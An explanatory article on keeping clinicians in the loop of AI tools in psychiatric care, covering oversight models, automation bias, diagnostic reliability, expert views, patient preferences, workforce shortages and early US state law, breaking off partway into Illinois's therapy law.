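# Human-in-the-loop AI in psychiatric care and where it breaks down

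## What does it mean to keep a clinician in the loop?

Human-in-the-loop AI requires a person to review or approve each output before it takes effect. In psychiatric care that person is usually a psychiatrist, psychologist, nurse or therapist. The output may be a suggested diagnosis, a warning of suicide risk, a draft clinical note or a message to a patient. Health systems, companies and lawmakers often cite the clinician's review as the reason such tools are safe.

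Keeping a clinician in the loop can involve very different amounts of work. One clinician might interview the patient and then compare the AI's suggestion with their own conclusion, while another clicks "approve" on the summary of an interview they never attended. How much protection a clinician offers depends on what they are looking for, what they can see and what they can change.

### One patient's path through care

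Maria, an invented patient, is 34. Her family doctor has referred her to a psychiatric clinic because she feels low, sleeps badly and has stopped seeing friends. For ten days two years ago, she slept three hours a night, spent heavily and felt wonderful. She does not think of that as illness and will not mention it unless someone asks.

Before her first appointment, Maria fills in an online questionnaire. Software sorts her answers, proposes how urgent her case is and writes a summary. The clinician who reads the summary should check that the questions were thorough enough and that the proposed urgency fits her case. In *Perceptions and insights*, a study of AI-assisted psychiatric triage at an outpatient hospital, one participant found the system acceptable but thought it could miss people who do not fit the usual pattern.

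At the appointment, the clinician uses decision support, software that offers a diagnosis, risk estimate or treatment suggestion and leaves the decision to the clinician. The software suggests that Maria has depression. The clinician should check that she meets the criteria and ask about what the summary leaves out: alcohol, thyroid disease, and earlier periods of unusually high mood, which would point to bipolar disorder. If nobody asks about these, the diagnosis could be wrong even if everything on the screen is accurate.

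Another program uses Maria's health record to estimate her chance of a suicide attempt over the coming months. Whether the score is high or low, the clinician should compare it with what Maria says today and with events not yet in the record, such as a breakup last weekend, and then decide what to do.

The software then proposes an antidepressant. The clinician should check the dose, Maria's other medicines, her earlier reactions, any plans for pregnancy and what she wants. They should also recheck the diagnosis, because an antidepressant on its own can trigger mania in some people with bipolar disorder. A reviewer who checks only whether the drug suits depression will miss this risk and approve it.

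Meanwhile, an AI tool called an ambient scribe has recorded the consultation and drafted a clinical note from it. The clinician should check the draft against their memory of the consultation, looking for omissions, things nobody said, and statements attributed to the wrong person, such as the patient's brother's overdose recorded as her own. Once signed, the note will serve as evidence for the next clinician and input for the next piece of software. Yang and Ha (2026), in *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, warn that AI outputs in counseling may influence diagnostic framing, the recognition of risk and the content of the record, and that a fluent summary is not enough to make a tool safe.

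Between visits, Maria can write to a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to generate text. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes one such chatbot, a coach at Grow Therapy, the US company where three of the paper's five authors work. No clinician approves the coach's replies. A separate LLM checks each message for signs of danger. When it detects a serious concern, the system pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and notifies the therapist. This handover from the AI to a human clinician is called an escalation. The therapist should then judge whether the alarm is real, see to the patient's safety and decide whether to switch the coach back on.

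### Three forms of oversight

In human-in-the-loop review, a clinician can hold back an output until they are satisfied with it, as they can with Maria's diagnosis, prescription and note. The term is often also used for looser arrangements like the coach, whose replies nobody holds back.

A clinician who must approve each output can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient, but has to spend time reviewing every output, good or bad.

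Under a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the AI acts by itself while people monitor it, handle flagged cases and check samples. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026) draw the same distinction in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review with a core of 134 studies: an in-the-loop system needs human participation to function, while an on-the-loop system runs without it but lets people step in. Much then depends on which cases are flagged. If Maria writes that she has "sorted everything out" and the safety model classes the message as good news, her therapist gets no alert.

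Retrospective review means checking all or a sample of an AI's decisions after they take effect. It comes too late for a message Maria has already read, though a clinician who finds a wrong prescription the next morning can still phone her. It is more useful for later patients. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone halts or corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs to recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system.

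Actual deployments mix these approaches. Clinicians at Grow Therapy also read past conversations, prioritizing safety events and sampling more heavily from conversations with low automated scores or unusual length. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, which does little for any one patient but is the part of the review most likely to reveal what the flagging misses.

State bills also differ in the form of oversight they would require. *Governing AI in Mental Health*, a review of legislation across the 50 US states, describes some bills that would make clinicians verify AI outputs and others that would require real-time supervision or continuous monitoring. Experts disagree about which tasks need a clinician's approval.

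### The jobs a clinician takes on

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles a regulator might want a human to play and complain that policymakers rarely say which one they mean. For a psychiatric clinician, these roles reduce to roughly four jobs.

The most obvious role for a human in the loop is catching errors. Crootof and colleagues give a cautionary example from outside medicine. Michigan's unemployment agency let software accuse people of fraud and start collecting money from them with no human involved, and a later audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong. Human review did not make the accusations reliable either, since 44 percent of the reviewed ones were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the difference between these rates doesn't cleanly measure how much the reviewers helped.

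A clinician also adds context, which is a different skill, because the AI's output may be right on average but wrong for this person. The same article gives an example from general medicine. Software that estimates a treatment's risk may assume that blood transfusions are available, but the patient may be a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. In Maria's case, the context might be a planned pregnancy or a job she would lose if a drug made her drowsy.

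Someone also has to explain the decision to the patient, listen to her objections, and treat her as a person rather than a record. This matters to patients. Participants in *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* were open to AI for intake, symptom monitoring and decision support, provided that humans supervised the final decisions.

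The clinician's last job is to bear responsibility. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, which uses diabetes care as its example, notes that a physician who uses decision support may have to answer for a bad recommendation, because the physician makes the final decision and others expect them to verify the recommendation. Crootof and colleagues accept this where the human has the power, information, judgment and time to decide. They borrow the term "liability sponge" for a human who lacks these and takes the blame for an outcome they could not have changed.

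A clinician can do one of these jobs well without doing another. A psychiatrist who kindly explains a wrong diagnosis, answers every question and signs the form has cared for the patient and accepted responsibility, but has not caught the error.

### What a real check needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. They need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would avert it. They need self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention. They also need fitting intentions, which means they must want to reduce the risk. On this account, the first three conditions together make a person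 morally responsible for the outcome, so a hospital cannot make a clinician morally responsible merely by putting their name under the AI's output.

In a clinic, these conditions mean that the reviewer needs access to the underlying information and enough time to check it. Someone who sees only the AI's summary of Maria's questionnaire can check whether the suggested diagnosis follows from the summary, but not whether the summary is accurate. A clinician with forty drafts to approve in an hour has ninety seconds for each, which may be enough to spot a wrong dose but not to replay an interview.

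A competent overseer needs to know both psychiatry and how the particular tool goes wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends training that includes cases in which the AI is known to be wrong. It also says that overseers should know they may overrule the system, and that doing so should not hurt their careers when they are measured against a target for the number of cases handled.

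A clinician in the loop needs the authority to override the AI, which means rejecting or changing what it proposed. That authority can easily exist in name only. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the human's objections by default. Paperwork can have a similar effect. If clinicians must file a report after each override but not after each approval, some will approve outputs they doubt. Gaube and colleagues say that poor design creates an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

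The hardest requirement to meet is that the clinician's judgment be independent of the AI's. Once clinicians have read "depression" on the screen, they tend to notice the facts that fit it, an effect called anchoring. Two opposite failures can follow. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. Under-reliance is ignoring or overruling correct AI output. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is most likely when a system works well, because it is then rational for users to focus on other things. Carelessness becomes a habit if nothing bad happens for a while.

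The same clinician can show both failures. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, warns of clinicians who favor the AI's conclusion when it matches their first impression and dismiss it when it does not. Such a clinician will not catch a mistake that they and the software both make.

### Why psychiatric judgments are hard to verify

A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a head scan can look at the scan, show it to a colleague, or order another one. A psychiatrist who doubts that a patient has depression has the patient's account, the patient's manner in the room and perhaps what a relative says. *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning* (Pierotti and Cremaschi, 2026) describes two steps of interpretation in any such assessment. The patient turns an experience into words, and the clinician works out what the words mean. Shame or lack of insight can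 distort the first step, and identical sentences from two patients may reflect quite different processes.

A reviewer who reads an AI summary is one step further removed from the patient. How much this weakens the review is uncertain. Pierotti and Cremaschi propose that the clinician's own felt response to the patient helps to ground the diagnosis, which would count against review at a distance. But they concede that clinical supervisors may help to explain patients they have never met.

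Psychiatry has few tests that can settle a dispute. *A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry* (Chen, Schultebraucks and Wu, 2026) reports that few of the many proposed biomarkers, or measurable signs of a disorder, are fit for clinical use. In one study of 1,801 patients, a classifier combining many kinds of brain imaging identified major depression with about 62 percent accuracy. In schizophrenia, models that predicted treatment outcomes fell to chance level when researchers applied them to independent trials.

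The reference standard, the judgment or outcome a study uses to decide whether an answer is correct, is usually the opinion of other clinicians, and clinicians disagree. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, sent written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received two of nine cases and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses. Two doctors with the same case agreed on the diagnosis about 55 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. Neither rank nor years of experience made a statistically significant difference to agreement.

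The doctors matched the reference diagnosis in 66 percent of assessments, ranging from 37 percent for one case of schizophrenia to 94 percent for the case of bipolar disorder. The researchers had set the reference diagnosis by expert consensus for most of the cases. Four of the nine cases came from the schizophrenia spectrum, which pulled the average down, and the doctors were reading written cases, so they could not ask follow-up questions. However, those cases included every relevant fact, whereas Maria's ten days of elation are not written down.

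Other studies find better agreement. The usual measure is kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza (2025) pooled 93 studies in *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* and found average kappas from 0.60 for post-traumatic stress disorder to 0.73 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, with large differences between studies. Boberg and colleagues cite lower figures from the field trials of DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, where kappa was 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for depression and 0.20 for generalized anxiety. Psychiatric diagnosis is far from arbitrary on either set of figures. But a reviewer who overrules the AI may be replacing one defensible opinion with another, and an auditor will mostly have to ask a third clinician which was right.

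The same uncertainty applies to the AI. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* shows that a depression model trained on providers' diagnoses reflects the clinician's reading of the symptoms more than the patient's report of them. *AI and mental health*, a philosophical critique, adds that predicting diagnostic labels accurately doesn't show that the labels are valid. An AI and the clinician reviewing its output may therefore agree because both learned the same diagnostic convention.

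Some parts of Maria's care are easier to check. Any attentive reader can compare the dose in the note with the prescription. Daniel Barron, writing in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, distinguishes decisions based on outside measurements from those based on a clinician's trained judgment, and argues that the amount of oversight should be set for each task. The tasks people most want a clinician to check, especially diagnosis, tend to be those where the quality of the check is hardest to measure.

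### The arithmetic of a check

A reviewer can remove errors and can also introduce them. Suppose the AI errs at rate *e*. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *d* of the errors, and spoils a share *w* of the outputs that were correct. The error rate after review is then

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first term is the AI errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. Automation bias lowers *d*, and under-reliance raises *w*.

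The figures below are invented, only to illustrate the calculation for 1,000 outputs. The careful reviewer catches 60 percent of errors and the hurried one catches 30 percent. Both introduce errors into 2 percent of correct outputs.

| Invented case | AI errors | Caught | Added by reviewer | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI errs 5% of the time, careful reviewer | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
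| AI errs 5% of the time, hurried reviewer | 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| AI errs 1% of the time, careful reviewer | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

With the weaker AI, the careful reviewer reduces the errors from 50 to 39, while the hurried reviewer increases them. With the better AI, even the careful reviewer introduces more errors than they fix. Catching all ten of the AI's errors would still leave about 20 that the reviewer introduced by changing correct outputs.

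In general, review lowers the error count only if the number of errors it corrects, *ed*, is larger than the number of correct outputs it spoils, (1 − *e*)*w*. The careful reviewer adds more errors than they remove once the AI's error rate falls below about 3.2 percent. To still be of use below that rate, they would have to spoil fewer correct outputs. With an AI that errs 1 percent of the time, the limit is about 6 in every 1,000.

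The formula treats all errors alike, but a missed diagnosis of bipolar disorder can do far more damage than a clumsy edit to a correct note. In the last row of the table, the reviewer removes 6 errors and adds about 20, so the review is worth having if the errors it removes are, on average, more than 3.3 times as harmful as those it adds.

A clinic also cannot work out *d* and *w* from concordance, the share of cases in which the reviewing clinician agrees with the AI. In the invented example, the careful reviewer changes 49 of 1,000 outputs from the weaker AI, agreeing with it 95.1 percent of the time. The hurried reviewer agrees 96.6 percent of the time, and patients end up with more errors. A clinician who approved every output without reading it would reach 100 percent. Distinguishing between these reviewers requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and for diagnosis that depends on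 the opinion of other clinicians.

The calculation also assumes that *d* stays the same when the AI improves, which is unlikely. Scult and colleagues cite vigilance research from outside psychiatry in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) draws the same conclusion from work on human inspectors, who miss rare targets disproportionately often, so checking can become harder when output is very accurate. The number of errors also depends on volume. In an example from the same paper, AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, and the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

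## Why do experts disagree about whether a clinician is always needed?

In 2025 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked experts in medicine, psychology, law and technology whether AI in mental health care must always have a human in the loop, seeking a range of views rather than a consensus. Their answers ranged from "always" to the suggestion that clinicians might need an AI to check them. The experts disagree partly about facts, such as whether patients do better when a clinician reviews the AI's work, and partly about what patients are owed, which trials can't settle.

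### The experts' answers

Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist at Harvard, says a human must always be in the loop. He argues that nobody has shown AI can evaluate its own workings without bias, and he knew of no study of real outcomes showing that AI is safe and effective in mental health care. He cites primary care research in which AI did well on multiple-choice questions but poorly in conversations between doctors and patients. He expects AI to improve, but wants human experts from outside each project to judge the results. Independent experts could do this retrospectively, without anyone approving each output, but Kleinman also says AI should never operate independently of clinical judgment.

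Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, who led the first clinical trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on generative AI, thinks a clinician is always needed for now. In 2025 he saw no scenario in which generative AI could safely treat a diagnosed mental illness by itself. Therabot's trial had strong results, he writes, but people monitored the chatbot throughout. He thinks regulators should set the amount of oversight for each tool according to its use, its risks, the evidence that it is safe and effective, and its record of working safely alone. He also says human involvement can take different forms, so the oversight he supports could mean monitoring a chatbot or approving each message.

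Daniel Barron, who directs a digital research program at two Boston hospitals, thinks the need for a clinician depends on the task. AI can book a follow-up or give standard advice about sleep with little supervision, but it needs a lot to make a definitive diagnosis. He would define each task, describe how the AI does it and compare that with how people do it now. Barron also believes that all of medicine should become more suitable for automation as trials turn clinicians' intuitions into measurements and protocols. If he is right, fewer tasks should need a clinician as psychiatry's measurements improve.

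Hank Greely, who works on the law and ethics of new biomedical technologies, puts the burden of proof on the people promoting AI. He would require a human until they have solid evidence that AI alone works at least as well for a given kind of patient and treatment. He allows that care might sometimes be better without "potentially interfering humans". But he says it is hard to judge what counts as better, because removing the clinician might make care less safe but cheaper, and so available to more people.

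Robert Levenson, who studies the psychology and physiology of emotion, asks whether clinicians should also have an AI in the loop. Supervisors often check trainee therapists' work, but rarely do so after training ends. An AI might listen to recorded sessions for signs of suicide risk, or suggest a diagnosis from a set of psychological tests. Levenson wonders whether any client would want a therapist who works without such tools if they prove reliable.

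Jacobson and Greely would both remove the clinician if the evidence supported it, while Kleinman names no evidence that would justify this. People can also disagree about oversight because they classify the same chatbot differently. In its introduction to the question, the Academy notes that if a chatbot is therapy, a licensed clinician would prescribe it, monitor its effects and manage any harm. Without a clinician, it would resemble an over-the-counter medicine. If it is a companion, it might need much less oversight, although a vulnerable user could suffer the same harm either way.

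### The augmented clinician

Ruan, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a stricter proposal in *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare*. They call the human in the loop a "non-negotiable default" and would give the clinician final authority over every clinical decision. AI would analyze data and recognize patterns, while people would provide empathy and ethical judgment. Clinicians would have to be able to examine the AI's reasoning, and patients would have to consent to its use.

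In an example from Ruan and colleagues, software reads a depressed patient's record, laboratory results and questionnaire, then writes a short brief on risks and treatment options. The clinician reads it beforehand and spends the session talking with the patient. Ruan and colleagues also want lawmakers to ban autonomous AI therapy and autonomous crisis response.

The paper is a perspective article and doesn't test the arrangement. It acknowledges that the arrangement could fail if verifying the AI's output becomes a burden that takes time away from the patient. Its case for a clinician, like most, combines several arguments that support different kinds of oversight.

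### Context the AI lacks

A clinician's review is most useful when the clinician has information the AI lacks. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* draws on interviews with 24 adults, held between May and December 2024. One participant had suffered rare side effects from every medicine they had taken, and wanted a person who knew this to adjust their doses. Another said that psychiatry depends on how patients say things and on what else is happening in their lives.

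The argument that a clinician is needed to supply information the AI lacks works only if the reviewer has that information and uses it to improve more decisions than they make worse. Researchers could test this by recording the reason for each override and following what happened to the patient. A doctor who has treated someone for ten years would probably do well on this test, while a remote reviewer who sees only the information given to the AI has no extra context to add.

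Much of this argument may no longer hold if AI improves. Clinicians can record a patient's history of side effects, and Barron expects speech analysis and behavior monitoring to capture some of what clinicians now notice in person. Clinicians can also misread context. The OCD paper cites evidence that, in some structured diagnostic tasks, generative AI is less likely than mental health professionals to be distracted by a patient's trauma when diagnosing another disorder.

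A psychiatrist who checks an AI's recommendations can still miss context, as a case from Kingston, Ontario, shows. *Perceptions and insights* surveyed patients whose written accounts and questionnaires went through an AI triage system. The software proposed a severity, an urgency and a type of care for each case, and a psychiatrist confirmed every recommendation. One patient complained that the AI had diagnosed depression when the real problem was attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The system did not make diagnoses, and the researchers think some patients misunderstood its role. But if this patient was right about the ADHD, the psychiatrist had not identified it when confirming the triage recommendation.

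### The therapeutic relationship

Ruan and colleagues cite research that found the therapeutic alliance, meaning the trust and shared goals between patient and therapist, to be the strongest predictor of successful treatment. They argue that AI can imitate understanding a person's perspective but cannot share their feelings. They acknowledge a study that found users' bonds with a chatbot comparable to those in human therapy, but consider the comparison mistaken because the chatbot feels nothing for the user.

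Experts disagree partly about whether human relationships make treatment work better. If they do, a trial that randomly assigns patients to AI alone, a clinician alone or both should show it in symptoms and dropout rates. Patients who have a stronger bond with their therapist tend to do better, but this doesn't prove that the bond helps, because patients who are already improving may warm to their therapists. Better AI could disprove the claim that treatment works better with a human, but not the separate belief that being understood by another person matters even when symptom scores are the same.

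Both versions support having a clinician spend time with the patient, but neither gives a reason to have a clinician approve messages to people they will never meet. The psychiatrist Christoph Correll even argues for more automation because clinicians' time is valuable. In *AI and the Future of Psychiatry* (2026), he proposes that patients give their history to an avatar at home and correct its summary, leaving the visit for their main complaint. He is developing a commercial decision-support system, so he has a stake in the answer.

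The Kingston patients also received online therapy, with differing amounts of human contact. One said they would not have finished without their care provider. Another began inventing homework answers to please the person who telephoned each week, which made the homework useless as a guide to how the patient was doing. That patient eventually quit.

### When a patient is in danger

If Maria, the invented patient, writes to her chatbot at three in the morning that she has collected enough pills to kill herself, a clinician can telephone her, reach her sister or arrange an emergency assessment. Ruan and colleagues would require the AI to pass such an alert to a human professional. Jacobson lists missed or mishandled crises among the reasons the risks of removing oversight were still unacceptable.

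This argument holds only if the system notices the danger, somebody is available at three in the morning, and their response helps. A clinic can measure the share of crises that trigger an alert and how quickly someone makes contact, but it is much harder to measure whether contact prevents deaths. The argument also supports escalation rather than approval in advance. A therapist who reads Maria's messages on Monday is formally in the loop but can't help her on Saturday night.

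Levenson warns against judging AI by its worst incidents without asking how often human therapists' patients come to similar harm. Comparing the two rates is fair but requires a great many patients. If no serious harm occurs among 300 users in a trial, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95 percent confidence limit. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 users without a single case. A trial large enough to show that a chatbot relieves depression may therefore be far too small to show that it is safe without a human.

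Better AI could detect danger more reliably than clinicians do. People would still have to visit a patient or bring her to hospital, but they need not be the people who supervise the chatbot.

### What patients want

The people with OCD mostly wanted AI to assist clinicians rather than replace them. One did not mind a therapist using AI to confirm the right treatment, but would dislike the AI "answering me directly instead of the therapist". Another would welcome phone software that detected the start of a manic episode, but doubted they would like a bot as a therapist. A few strongly doubted that AI could be accurate, while one thought wrong diagnoses were unlikely to be a problem with current technology.

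The interviews were mainly about digital health tools, with one prepared question about AI, and 14 of the 24 participants lived in California. Having OCD may also have shaped their answers. Several valued a clinician's reassurance, but people with OCD often seek reassurance, and too much of it can keep the disorder going, so what comforts them may not help them recover. Some also feared for their privacy, and a human reviewer does little about that, since the AI still receives the data and one more person reads it.

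Patients in Kingston cared a great deal about access. One said their family doctor could not get them a psychiatrist and the trial had made it possible. Another reported getting the right help and medication after 37 years. A third would accept AI for intake but not for diagnosis or treatment. Of the 101 patients in the program, 45 answered the survey, so people with strong feelings may be overrepresented. Some of the researchers had helped develop the system.

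Patients who already have a psychiatrist tend to value that care. Arbanas, Badurina and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Psychiatry*, surveyed 121 outpatients in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, about a third of whom had schizophrenia-related disorders. Average satisfaction was 4.67 out of 5 for psychiatrists and 3.66 for ChatGPT. Patients praised the chatbot's availability but missed personal contact. A US survey cited by the Academy found that one in four Americans would rather talk to a chatbot than a human therapist. Neither survey shows whether chatbots or clinicians give better care.

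Studies from general medicine give a better idea of how much people would give up to have a clinician involved. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* surveyed 313 patients in a US health system that serves many poorer people, and 82 percent called clinician oversight critical to their trust. But when people are asked only whether oversight matters, they can ask for it without giving anything up.

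Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that an AI was diagnosing their rash from a photograph. Each person chose one visit from each of six pairs. The visits varied at random in the AI's accuracy, official approvals and training data, and in whether a clinician was present. A clinician's presence made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit.

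| Change in the imagined visit | Effect on the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| Clinician present rather than absent | +18.4 points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, rather than worse | +19.1 points |
| AI as good as a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI better than a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, rather than not | +11.1 points |

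Accuracy seems to matter most, but that depends on how accurate the AI is to begin with. Moving from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points, which is less than a clinician adds. People may therefore still want a clinician after AI becomes very accurate. The experiment also set the same cost for every visit and left out waiting times, so it can't show how many people would still choose a clinician if the wait were seven weeks. Its scenario was a rash, which is a poor guide to what people would want if they had suicidal thoughts.

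Researchers could run the same experiment with psychiatric patients and add price and delay as factors. But patients' wishes would justify requiring a clinician for everyone only if nearly all patients wanted one despite the price and delay, or if there were a reason to impose the majority's preference on the rest. If preferences vary, they support a right to ask for a clinician. Better AI may change how many people use that right, but it doesn't remove the reason for offering it.

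### Too few clinicians

Requiring a clinician helps only patients who can see one. *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025*, a US government report from the National Center for Health Workforce Analysis, says that about 62 million American adults had a mental illness in 2024 and that 48 percent of them received no treatment. It also cites a National Council for Mental Wellbeing figure that patients wait an average of 48 days for mental health and addiction services. About 137 million people live in areas with an official shortage of mental health professionals. KFF's *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)* reports that 27 percent of the need in those areas is met.

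The shortage will not end soon. The government report projects that, if current patterns of use continue, the United States will have half the adult psychiatrists it needs in 2038. In England, nearly 397,000 children and young people were waiting for a first contact with community mental health services in the three months to January 2026, according to NHS Providers, which represents health service organizations. They had already waited a median of 321 days, up from 263 a year earlier. The median country has 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, according to WHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025). In low-income countries, fewer than 10 percent of people with psychosis receive care.

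In *AI-assisted therapy*, the psychiatrist Farid Sabet-Sharghi (2026) argues that critics compare AI with the wrong alternative. He writes that many patients get no therapy at all, which he considers far riskier than supervised AI. He has some of his patients clarify their problem with a clinician, work on it with an AI and then go over the results at the next visit. He thinks supervision determines whether AI harms or helps. But the people without a therapist, whose situation he uses to defend AI, have nobody to supervise them, so their choice may be between unsupervised AI and nothing.

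A review requirement limits access more when each review takes longer. The figures below are invented and are for a clinician with 30 hours a week.

| Invented arrangement | Average clinician time per patient | Patients per week |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician carries out the whole assessment | 60 minutes | 30 |
| AI interviews, clinician reviews every case | 15 minutes | 120 |
| AI interviews, clinician glances at every case | 3 minutes | 600 |
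| AI interviews, clinician reviews one case in ten | 1.5 minutes | 1,200 |

A clinician who spends 15 minutes reviewing each case can still serve four times as many patients as one who spends an hour with each, so a shortage of clinicians doesn't by itself make it necessary to drop review. If demand is higher than that, the clinic has to either rush the reviews or leave most cases unchecked. Reviewing a sample of one case in ten reaches the most people, but the other nine patients get no individual review.

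The access argument holds only if clinicians' time is what limits the service and unreviewed AI does more good than the care people would otherwise get. A trial can test both conditions by comparing AI with review, AI without review and the usual wait. The answer will vary by place. One Kingston patient had hoped to see a psychiatrist right after the online program, but faster triage didn't create the appointment they needed, and they went back to relying on a walk-in clinic.

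Of the 29.5 million American adults with a mental illness who went without treatment in 2024, only about 6.1 million felt they needed it. Among adults who reported an unmet need, 65 percent named cost as a main reason. Paying clinicians to review an AI service's work would raise its price, and Jacobson considers that expense the main drawback of oversight. More clinicians or better insurance would weaken the argument for using AI without a clinician to widen access, while better AI would strengthen it.

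### Fallible reviewers and false assurance

Levenson notes that people tire and lose concentration. Sabet-Sharghi adds that nobody usually examines how a therapist's beliefs steer a treatment, whereas a clinician can read and correct what an AI wrote. In *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment*, some focus group members doubted that human decisions are more transparent or reliable than AI's, and thought AI might notice early signs of failing treatment that people would miss.

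An imperfect reviewer can still catch mistakes, so fallibility alone doesn't defeat the case for review. The objection is serious when a check catches little but makes everyone feel safer. *Integrating symptom science and precision health to enhance palliative care outcomes*, an article from outside psychiatry, cites experimental evidence that keeping a human in the loop makes people more willing to accept an algorithm's advice without necessarily making decisions more accurate. The rash experiment shows how easily this could happen, since respondents trusted a diagnosis more when a clinician was present, even though they had no information about whether the clinician would catch the AI's mistakes.

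*Responsible AI in mental healthcare* found that people from industry, universities and public health agreed that mental health AI needs some form of human oversight, but few of them explained how it would work. Alison Darcy, who founded the therapy chatbot Woebot, notes in the Academy's report that the American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association are among those asking for a human in the loop.

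This objection holds if reviewers miss most of the errors that matter, or add about as much harm as they remove, while patients and managers become less careful themselves. Researchers can test reviewers by planting known errors among real outputs and counting how many of those errors they correct. They can also ask patients and managers how much protection they think the review gives. Better AI would often strengthen the objection, since it leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch.

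A check that fails such a test should be fixed or removed, but its failure doesn't show that the AI is safe alone. A hospital that learns its psychiatrists miss most of an AI's dangerous prescriptions has as much reason to stop using the AI as to end the psychiatrists' review.

### Someone who answers for the decision

Suppose Maria becomes manic, refuses help and starts driving at night with her headlights off. Her hospital is considering whether to detain her, and software that predicts harm more accurately than her psychiatrist recommends doing so. Many people would still think a person should decide. Involuntary admission is common, accounting for nearly half of admissions to psychiatric hospitals, according to WHO.

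The argument is that anyone who takes away Maria's freedom owes her a justification. She should be able to face someone who considered her case, can listen to her objections and change the decision, and will take the blame if it was wrong. Members of the eating-disorder focus groups similarly said that clinicians remain accountable even though their judgment may be unreliable. They worried that an AI could reach a decision that was logically valid but ethically unacceptable.

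The argument that Maria is owed a human decision doesn't depend on the psychiatrist being more accurate than the AI, so a more accurate AI would not defeat it. But the psychiatrist must have a real say. A hospital can measure whether psychiatrists see the evidence, have time to hear the patient and sometimes depart from the recommendation, but these measurements can't show whether Maria is owed a human decision. Legal liability doesn't settle that question either, because the psychiatrist may be only a "liability sponge", there to take legal responsibility for the AI's errors.

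One reply is that an institution could answer for the decision. A hospital board could choose the software, publish its error rate, hear appeals and compensate people it wrongly detained. Greely's position is compatible with this. He would let AI work without a human directly involved, but argues from political theory that people must decide whether and how society uses it. Ruan and colleagues want an individual clinician to be responsible for each decision. Maria could then argue with that clinician before she is detained, whereas she might be able to appeal to the board only afterward.

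Accuracy still matters because a wrong decision can deprive someone of their freedom or of protection they need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that psychiatrists get 150 of 1,000 detention decisions wrong and the software gets 100 wrong. If psychiatrists decided alone, 50 more people would be harmed in one of these ways. As a compromise, psychiatrists could decide with the software's advice. But if they always follow it, Maria's hearing is a formality, and if they often depart from it, they may make some of the 50 extra mistakes. The compromise works best if patients' objections reveal facts that the software missed, and hospitals could record how often that happens.

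If such facts turn out to be rare, someone has to decide how many extra mistakes to accept in order to have a human who is answerable for the decision. Research can measure how many extra mistakes occur, but whether to accept them is a value judgment. They may be acceptable for detention or forced medication, where the patient has lost the power to refuse. They are much harder to justify for a reminder to go to bed on time, which Maria can ignore.

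## What do the rules require, and who is liable?

Most American rules on who must check AI in mental health care come from the states, and nearly all are less than two years old. In *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots*, a review for the app company Veisund, Moen (2026) counted six states with laws aimed at these tools and found no federal statute. The National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) also lists Colorado and Maine. Several of these laws resemble the one Illinois passed in 2025, and Rhode Island copied that law's structure almost word for word.

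### Illinois's therapy law

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806) took effect on August 1, 2025. It allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public, and they may delegate only some of the work to AI.

Licensed professionals may use AI for "administrative support", such as scheduling, billing and appointment messages that contain no therapeutic advice. They may also use it for "supplementary support", which includes preparing therapy notes, finding referrals and analyzing anonymized data on clients' progress. A licensed professional must review the data analysis and keeps "full responsibility" for everything the AI produces in these supporting roles.

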